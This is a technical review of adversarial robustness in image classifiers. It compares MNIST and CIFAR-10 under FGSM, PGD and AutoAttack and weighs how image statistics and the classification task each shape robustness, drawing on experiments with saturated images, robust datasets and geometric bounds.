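# Whether image statistics and the classification task each shape the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

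## The question, and why digits and objects are compared

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "seven" or "horse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a training algorithm adjusts their internal numbers, called parameters, using many labelled examples. The best ones rarely mislabel ordinary pictures. But someone who can compute how the network's output depends on each pixel can find a small change to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network return a wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and they call a classifier robust to the extent that it withstands these changes.

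How robust a classifier can be made depends heavily on what it has to classify. The usual example comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained one network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and another on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), with the same kind of defence for both. Under the strongest attack in the paper, the digit network still labelled 89.3% of test images correctly, and the photograph network 45.8%. The digit network did better even though the attack on it could change each pixel almost ten times as much, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 8/255 (about 0.03) for the photographs.

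Digits and photographs differ both as images and in the question that the network has to answer about them, and either difference could make digits easier. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) asked how much each contributes to the gap in robustness, and whether they act separately or together.

### Measuring a small change

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers x between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour one. A perturbation is a second list δ of the same length, and the network receives x + δ. To limit the size of δ one needs a norm, a rule that turns the whole list into a single size. Two are common in this field:

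$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker's change may have.

How much an attacker can change an image depends heavily on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by the full ε, whereas an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 an attacker can change a single number by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them by 0.031, which comes to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform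 grey, so no classifier can be robust at that budget. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is more than half of that limit.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation of a large network's inputs, so in practice "worst" means the strongest attack anyone has tried. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

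Training comes in two kinds. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when a network with parameters θ gives little probability to the correct label y. Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on unperturbed images. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the same problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

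For each training image, the inner step searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. The 89.3% and 45.8% figures come from networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

### Attacks, and why a weak one misleads

The simplest attack still in wide use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list g that records how fast the loss rises as each number in x increases. For a small δ the loss grows by roughly the sum of the products δᵢgᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest when every δᵢ equals +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. This gives the attack in one line:

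$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The digit network of Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images after standard training, but a single FGSM step at ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. Using digit images is therefore not enough to make an ordinary network with standard training robust at this budget.

FGSM rests on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. For a network with some defence this is often false. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

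$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to within ε. The attack usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image, and the attacker can restart it from many such points and keep the best result. During training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

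The same network can look much more or less robust depending on the attack. Their defended digit network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their photograph network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20. The scores fell because the stronger attacks found perturbations that the weaker ones missed.

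PGD can fail even worse when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct label. The gradient of the usual loss can then become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant. This rescaling doesn't change the network's decisions, but it restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate measure of the network's robustness.

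Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed package of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. The classifier fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 published models whose defences involve no randomness and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a published 64.25% to zero.

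In their results, the most damaging attack was usually Square Attack on MNIST and a gradient attack on CIFAR-10. Running a single gradient attack on both datasets may therefore test the digits less severely than the photographs, which would make the gap in robustness look bigger than it is.

### The gap today

AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and the gap remains. Croce and Hein used it on the two networks from 2017 and found 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, both slightly below the original figures. The best CIFAR-10 result now comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), after researchers spent years enlarging the networks, adding training data and refining the training methods.

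| Networks | Attack | MNIST, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| The same, retested in 2020 | AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Best in the 2020 test by Croce and Hein | AutoAttack | 93.96% | 59.53% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | AutoAttack | not tested | 75.28% |

The 75.28% was still the highest CIFAR-10 figure at this budget when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 defended models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The MNIST record is harder to establish because RobustBench has no MNIST track. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) reported a further improvement on MNIST under AutoAttack later in 2020, but interest has mostly moved to other datasets. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial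 Robustness* (2019) had already described MNIST as the only dataset on which this kind of robustness looked even remotely close to solved, and noted that researchers had moved on to larger ones.

The old MNIST figure of 93.96% is at least reliable. A mathematical certificate for the same network proves that no attack within the perturbation budget can lower its accuracy below 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

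Both the attack and the network's mistakes on unperturbed images lower robust accuracy. Accounting for clean accuracy narrows the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 but does not close it. The MNIST network has a clean accuracy of 98.38% and loses about 4 points under attack. The CIFAR-10 record holder has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and loses about 18 points, under an attack with roughly a tenth of the perturbation budget.

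MNIST and CIFAR-10 are given different budgets partly because photographs of different things can lie very close together. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that the nearest training images from different classes are about 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. Under a budget of ε, if two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart in the ℓ∞ norm, some third image is within ε of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. A budget of 0.3 therefore requires a separation of 0.6. MNIST meets this requirement, but the closest pairs on CIFAR-10 do not, so no classifier could be robust on both images in those pairs. A budget of 8/255 requires a separation of only 0.063, which even the closest CIFAR-10 pairs exceed.

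### What changes between MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each a 28-by-28 greyscale image of a single handwritten digit. Each image consists of 784 numbers, most of them at or near 0 or 1, because a pixel is usually either background or ink. The ten classes are the digits 0 to 9.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs. They are 32×32 pixels and in colour, with pixel values spread across the whole range between 0 and 1. The dataset also has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

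Because MNIST pixels are nearly binary, rounding them to the nearest whole number can undo adversarial changes. A background pixel at 0, for example, can rise to at most 0.3 under the MNIST budget, and rounding returns it to 0. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rounding the inputs gave an MNIST network with only standard training about the same robustness as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The paper identified no comparably simple step for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

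A little probability theory makes the two differences precise. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting image x together with label y, and this factors as

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

P(x) is the image distribution, meaning which pictures occur and how often, regardless of their labels. P(y|x) is the task, meaning the rule that assigns labels to pictures, including the number of classes and how fine the distinctions between them are. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) studied robustness in these terms in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, varying P(x) while trying to hold P(y|x) constant.

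Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 changes both the image statistics and the classification task. The images change from grey strokes on a plain background to coloured scenes, and the task changes from identifying digits to identifying kinds of object. Both datasets have ten classes, so a random guess is right 10% of the time on either, but little else is the same. Comparing 89.3% with 45.8% is therefore not enough to show which factor is responsible for the difference.

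The images and the task can be changed separately. Keeping every CIFAR-10 photograph but asking only whether it shows an animal or a vehicle changes the task and leaves the images alone. Brightening every photograph slightly and keeping its label changes the images. Strictly speaking, it also changes P(y|x), because the labelling rule now has to apply to new pixel values, but Ding and colleagues treat the task as approximately fixed as long as each altered picture still plainly shows the same thing. This report uses "the same task" in that sense.

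The difficulty of classifying unperturbed images does not explain the gap in robustness very well either. Ding and colleagues noted that the best clean accuracies on the two datasets were within 3 percentage points of each other, while the robust accuracies were far apart.

Kunhardt and colleagues describe both datasets as collections of "natural images", meaning images representative of the real world. The term can mislead, because vision scientists more often reserve it for photographs of real scenes, and a cropped, centred digit on an empty background doesn't fit that description well. In this literature, "natural" often means little more than that nobody made the pictures specially for the experiment.

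Researchers have explained the gap in four ways. The first attributes it to the images. Ding and colleagues argue that a change in P(x) alone can make robustness easy or hard to reach, even when every picture keeps its label. The second attributes it to the task, because the labels determine where the boundaries between classes must run and hence how far a typical picture lies from the nearest one. Kunhardt and colleagues hold that both matter, each by itself and in combination. The fourth attributes the gap mainly to the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues leaned that way in 2017, when they wrote that larger networks and further work on their method should bring robustness on CIFAR-10 too.

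## The view that the images decide: changing pictures while keeping their labels

If the images account for the robustness gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, altering them while keeping every label should change how robust a network can become. To test this, Ding and colleagues made digits look more like photographs and photographs look more like digits, then trained new networks on each altered dataset. On one set of altered photographs, robust accuracy rose by 36 points, while the clean accuracy of networks given standard training fell by only two points.

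A second experiment, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), seemed to go further. It altered only the training images, and standard training on them still produced a partly robust network. Later tests undermined much of that result. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveys the wider literature on which properties of training data make networks vulnerable, but these two experiments bear most directly on the first view.

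### Smoothed digits and saturated photographs

Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, while CIFAR-10 pixels spread over the whole range. Ding and colleagues altered the images to narrow this difference. They smoothed each digit by averaging every pixel with its neighbours in a small square, then keeping the larger of the original value and the average. The stroke stays at full brightness and gains a soft grey border, which widens as the square grows from 2 to 8 pixels across. They also made a binarised MNIST by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

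For photographs they used an operation they call saturation, which pushes pixel values away from middle grey:

$$\hat{x}^{(p)}=\operatorname{sgn}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac{1}{2}$$

The level p sets the strength, and p = 2 leaves the picture unchanged. A pixel at 0.6 moves to about 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16, and at an infinite level every pixel becomes 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards grey, so the same pixel drops to 0.52 at level 1.

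For each variant, they trained one network on unperturbed images and another adversarially, then tested both on images altered the same way as the training images. The results therefore measure how robust a network can become on each kind of picture, not how robust a network trained on ordinary photographs is on altered ones. The attack was PGD, with a fixed perturbation budget of 0.3 and 40 steps for digits, and a fixed budget of 8/255 and 10 steps for photographs.

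The table gives some of their results. For the last column, the attack was meant to change the network's answer to the unperturbed image, whether or not that answer was correct. This separates vulnerability to the attack from ordinary mistakes.

| Variant | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Answers the attack failed to change |
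|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 68.7% |
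| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, infinite level | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.2% |

Smoothing images of digits lowers a network's robust accuracy by 15 points between the binarised and the most smoothed version, though a network with standard training classifies all the versions about equally well. Saturating photographs raises robust accuracy. At level 16 the attack changes fewer than 2% of the network's answers, so nearly all the remaining errors are ones it also makes without the attack. Beyond level 64 the clean accuracy of a network with standard training drops sharply, probably because so much saturation destroys information about the object.

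The effect doesn't depend on the size of the network. Robust accuracy on photographs rose from 45.5% to 75.5% between the original images and level 16 in a network a quarter as wide, and from 35.0% to 65.0% in one a sixteenth as wide.

These figures come from PGD alone, which is a weakness because Croce and Hein later found that other attacks do more damage on MNIST. Ding and colleagues also tested binarised digits without relying on an attack. They trained another network with Wong and Kolter's method, which proves an upper limit on the error rate under any perturbation within the budget. The limit was 3.00% on binarised MNIST, with a clean accuracy of 97.65%, while the lowest limit the method achieved on the original digits was 37.70%. The higher limit is partly due to the method, since a different one later certified 93.32% accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but the network was still more robust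 on binarised digits by this measure, as it was under PGD.

### Exposure, clothing and outlines

Heavy saturation is rare in practice. Gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power γ, is more common because cameras and editing software use it to adjust exposure. Values of γ below 1 brighten a picture and values above 1 darken it. Ding and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 1.4 on CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy of models with standard training barely changed, but both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied widely. Differences in lighting or camera settings could therefore lead to quite different robustness figures for two collections of photographs of the same objects.

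Real collections differ in many ways at once, which makes their influence harder to isolate. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often against models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points less often against models ten times as large. The lowest success rate, 10.3%, was against a model from the DINOv2 family, which is trained on a carefully selected collection. Models from the SigLIP family nearly matched it, but with about 155 times as much data. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than their number, but the models also differed in architecture and training method. The attacks were also of a different kind, such as masks, blur and changes of artistic style,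 with no limit ε on their size.

Fashion-MNIST allows a more controlled comparison. It has the same format as MNIST but contains greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. Ding and colleagues used an edge detector to make a second version that shows only the garments' outlines, as black-and-white lines, and kept every label the same.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
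|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines hold less information than the full pictures, and networks with standard training classify them less accurately. Yet robust accuracy is 21 points higher on the outlines, with the same ten classes. Changing only the images can therefore make a dataset harder to classify but easier to defend against adversarial attacks.

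The network must identify garments in the outlines and numerals in the binarised digits, but nearly all the pixels in both datasets are black or white. Under attack, the adversarially trained network loses 0.6 points of accuracy on the outlines and 0.8 on the digits, compared with 16 on the full clothing pictures. At this budget, the attack's success is much more closely related to the pixel values than to the subject of the pictures.

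### Why black-and-white images are easier to defend

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for their results. One is that the attacker has less room. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a middle-grey pixel can move both ways, while a black or white pixel can move only one. The volume of the region open to the attacker is

$$\mathrm{Vol}(x,\varepsilon)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}\big(\min\{x_i+\varepsilon,1\}-\max\{x_i-\varepsilon,0\}\big)$$

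where d is the number of pixel values. Halving the range of one pixel value halves the volume, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. On average, full saturation shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2 to the power 2,988.

To test whether this difference in volume affected robustness, they let the attack push pixels below 0 and above 1, which makes the volume of allowed perturbations the same for every image. Robust accuracy hardly changed, so they rejected the explanation. It went from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated photographs and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original photographs. The largest change among the variants tested was on binarised digits, from 98.1% to 96.1%.

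The other candidate was the distance between classes. Saturation moves images further apart, which leaves more space for a boundary between them. The distance measure takes the average ℓ2 distance from each image to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averages the smallest tenth of those averages within each class. This distance rose and fell with robust accuracy across most variants.

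Ding and colleagues then reduced the contrast of ordinary and binarised digits until both had the same distance between classes as the smoothed ones. At a distance of 7.12, robust accuracy was 91.3% on the smoothed digits, 94.6% on the ordinary ones and 98.6% on the binarised ones. The order was the same in two more sets with matched distances. Distance may contribute to the differences in robustness, but it can't fully explain them, and they left the question open.

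Rounding each pixel to black or white, the simple defence that works on ordinary MNIST, explains much of the pattern. It recovers a binarised digit exactly, even after its contrast is reduced, because the pixels are then at about 0.09 and 0.91, which is 0.41 from the midpoint, and the attacker can move them by only 0.3. Rounding may not recover a smoothed digit, because the attack can push the grey pixels along its border to either side of the midpoint.

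The same arithmetic applies to the photographs. CIFAR-10 stores each value as one of 256 levels, none of them exactly in the middle, and saturation at level 8 moves even the two middle ones to 0.125 away from 0.5, about four times the budget of 8/255. From level 8 upwards, rounding therefore turns any attacked photograph back into its fully saturated version, and standard training reaches 80.3% on those. Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracies between 78.1% and 79.9% from level 8 upwards. Their networks may not have learned to round, but these accuracies are close to where robust accuracy would level off if they had.

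On this reading, the strongest results depend on the size of ε compared with the gaps between pixel values. Saturation also raises a picture's contrast while ε stays fixed, so the same ε may be a smaller change relative to what the picture shows. Both points limit what we can infer about ordinary photographs from saturated ones. At lower saturation levels, however, some pixels remain within the attack's reach, and robust accuracy still rises steadily, from 43.2% to 51.7% at level 3.

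### The directions in which a network is vulnerable

Images also influence which perturbations succeed. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues split each picture into wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry broad shapes to fine ones that carry detail. For each band of patterns, they looked for the smallest change, built only from those patterns, that altered the network's decision. The results below come from networks with standard training.

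On MNIST and ImageNet, small coarse changes were enough to change the networks' answers, while fine changes had to be much larger. To test whether this was a quirk of the networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the coarse and fine patterns in every picture and trained again. The vulnerable directions largely swapped too. The swap preserves the ℓ2 distance between every pair of pictures, so changes in the distances between classes can't explain the result. The vulnerable directions didn't swap exactly, so the network's design probably has some influence too.

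CIFAR-10 networks were about equally vulnerable across all the frequency bands. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the finer patterns from the training photographs, a network trained on the edited photographs was much less sensitive to fine changes and still classified 89.67% of the test images correctly. They argue that networks place class boundaries along the directions that help predict the label and largely ignore the rest. Removing predictive detail makes a network less sensitive to changes in that detail, but it doesn't make the network robust overall, because an attacker can still change the coarse patterns.

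### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues built a general theory on a similar idea. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

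It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training favors any feature that predicts the label, so the network learns non-robust features along with robust ones. In this theory, adversarial perturbations work by changing patterns that help to classify ordinary pictures.

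To test the theory, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer computes the class scores from a list of numbers, which they write as g(x) and treat as the features the network uses. For each training image x they then picked another training image at random, regardless of its label, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to make its list match that of x:

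$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

Ilyas and colleagues gave each rebuilt image x_r the label of x. Because the starting image was random, whatever remained of it carried no information about the label, and only the features used by the robust network should still predict it. They then trained a new network in the standard way on these rebuilt images, known as the robust dataset, and tested it on the unaltered test images. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from a network with standard training.

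| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, robust dataset started from random noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

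Standard training on the robust dataset gave a network some robustness, even though its own training used no attacks. At the larger perturbation budget, the network had less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training achieves.

In a companion experiment, the network could learn only from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 image until a standard network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the class in ordinary images.

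An adversarially trained network helped to make the robust dataset, so the images may simply have carried that network's robustness over to the new one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images couldn't merely encode the first network's parameters. They accepted that the procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, but pointed out that they had changed only the training images. Their reply addresses the narrow objection about parameters, but the useful images still came out of adversarial training, so the experiment can't show that a natural collection of photographs would ever have the same effect.

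The theory also fits the first view imperfectly, because its definition of a useful feature includes the label y. A pattern that separates cats from dogs may be useless for telling animals from vehicles. Whether a dataset contains non-robust features therefore depends on the joint distribution P(x, y), and changing the task could add or remove them even if the images stayed the same. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence that the data matter, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from the images and how much from the labels.

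### Later tests of the robust dataset

Ilyas and colleagues attacked their networks before AutoAttack existed, using up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second gradient attack. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used AutoAttack to test both the robust dataset and their own method, which adjusts training images directly so that a simple mathematical model trained on them withstands attack.

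A small network with standard training on the adjusted MNIST digits of Tsilivis and colleagues resisted PGD but not AutoAttack. Under 40 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 97.17%, compared with 95.82% for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was zero, compared with 88.77% for adversarial training. Tsilivis and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10 as a robust dataset, using the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and tested four network designs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These networks also failed under AutoAttack. One design fell from 52.91% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack, and the best of the four kept 0.40%. The cause, which Croce and Hein had demonstrated, was that the networks were overconfident and their gradients almost vanished.

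In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a reason these figures were so low. Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, for instance by shifting and mirroring them. Augmentation makes a large difference on the robust dataset. With it, Li and colleagues measured 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original 21.85%.

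Li and colleagues also trained networks on the robust dataset using methods that learn from pictures without labels, then added a simple classifier. Most of the remaining robustness disappeared. With contrastive learning, one such method, robust accuracy was 0.23% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On images containing only non-robust features, the worst of four training methods reached about 31% of the accuracy it had on the original photographs, compared with at least 79% on the robust dataset. They concluded that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training, and that the data are not the only source of vulnerability.

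Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report the most recent replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. After standard training on a robust version of CIFAR-10, their network had a clean accuracy of 84.5%. Its accuracy under PGD was 42.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 83.2%, 78.8% and 61.6% at the same budgets.

| Test of the robust dataset (CIFAR-10) | Attack | Budget | Robust accuracy |
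|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | PGD | ℓ2, 0.5 | 21.85% |
| Li and colleagues | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 18.93% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, four designs, no augmentation | AutoAttack | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.19% to 6.94% |
| Tsilivis and colleagues, four designs, no augmentation | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.00% to 0.40% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD | ℓ∞, 3/255 | 42.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 2.0% |

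Crawford and colleagues tested whether so much robustness was lost because the attacks exploited accidental weak spots of one particular network, even though the rebuilt images contained only robust features. They trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting points and ran them on the perturbed images. If the perturbations exploited one network's weak spots rather than changing features of the data, they should have had little effect on the other networks. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful perturbations had so little effect. The network had evidently gone back to using non-robust features, which the procedure was meant to remove.

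They then rebuilt CIFAR-10 again, using this new network instead of the adversarially trained one. The resulting pictures looked much more like those made with an ordinary network than like those in the robust dataset. Crawford and colleagues infer that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network will use, because robust features can be built from non-robust ones, and standard training can break them back down.

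## What the geometry of an image distribution allows any classifier to achieve

The experiments so far tested particular trained networks, and other networks might be more robust. Theorists have therefore looked for limits on robustness that hold for every possible classifier and depend only on where the images lie in the space of all pictures. If such limits were strict for photographs and loose for digits, the images themselves would cause a gap in robustness that no training method could close.

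### Why points in high dimensions lie close to a boundary

An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label. An adversarial perturbation moves a point from its region into another, so robustness depends on how far typical points lie from the edge of their region. In high dimensions this distance can be surprisingly small because of a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

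Painting the southern half of an ordinary sphere of radius 1, then extending the paint by 0.1 along the surface, covers about 55% of the sphere. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same extension leaves less than one part in seven million unpainted, because nearly every point lies very close to the equator. A point's height above the equator is one of its 3,072 coordinates, and the squares of those coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size.

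By a classical theorem, the isoperimetric inequality, no set covering half the sphere grows less than a half-sphere does when both are extended by the same distance. Any set that covers at least half the sphere therefore comes within 0.1 of nearly every point.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. If a classifier labels less than half of the sphere "cat", the other labels cover more than half, so almost every point in the cat region is close to a point with a different label. This holds regardless of the boundary's shape or how the classifier was trained.

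### A limit for pictures, and what it assumes

Pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result there. Let U_c be the highest probability density of class c anywhere in the cube, a measure of how tightly its pictures are packed. Suppose the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube. Then, with at least the following probability, a random picture from class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 size at most ε:

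$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the images of a class are spread evenly over the whole cube, U_c is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. A change of Euclidean length 1 is small for an image. If all values change equally, each changes by 0.018 in a CIFAR-10 image and by 0.0014 in a 400 × 400 colour image.

Ding and colleagues considered ten equally large classes that together fill the cube evenly. Any nine of them cover 90% of the volume, and the points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 of those nine cover at least 99.4%. At most 0.6% of the cube, or about 6% of the tenth class, is farther away than that. A classifier with perfect clean accuracy would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 6% against perturbations of this size. Yet the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 70.90% against perturbations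 of the same size, so CIFAR-10 images must be distributed very differently from the classes in this example.

The theorem is also much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. At a budget of 8/255, the bound is negative even for uniformly distributed images, so it rules nothing out. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets grow almost as slowly in this norm as the bound allows, so a better proof would not improve it much.

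Two examples from Ding and colleagues show that changing only the labelling rule can change how many pictures are vulnerable, even when the distribution of pictures stays the same. In both, the pictures have 3,072 values each and are spread evenly over the cube, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. If the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, the attacker can change the label of only the 6% of pictures whose first value is close enough to 0.5. If the label instead depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5, more than 91% of pictures are vulnerable, because the average of thousands of independent values is almost always very close to 0.5 and the attacker can shift all of them at once.

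Even in the ℓ2 norm, the bound is useful only if U_c is moderate. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to be similar, so a class occupies a tiny part of the cube and its density there is enormous. If the images lie on a thin sheet with no volume, the density is infinite and the bound is useless. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the sheet by adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes the density finite but can still leave it far too high. For example, adding noise of up to 8/255 in either direction to a sheet of about 20 dimensions in CIFAR-10's space leaves a density on the order of 16^3000, and the bound remains negative for any perturbation an attacker would use.

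### What robustness requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the problem from the other side. They assumed that a robust classifier exists and worked out what this implies about the data. In their setting all pictures lie inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of pictures under perturbations of ℓ2 size up to ε, then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its pictures must lie in a set S with

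$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label.

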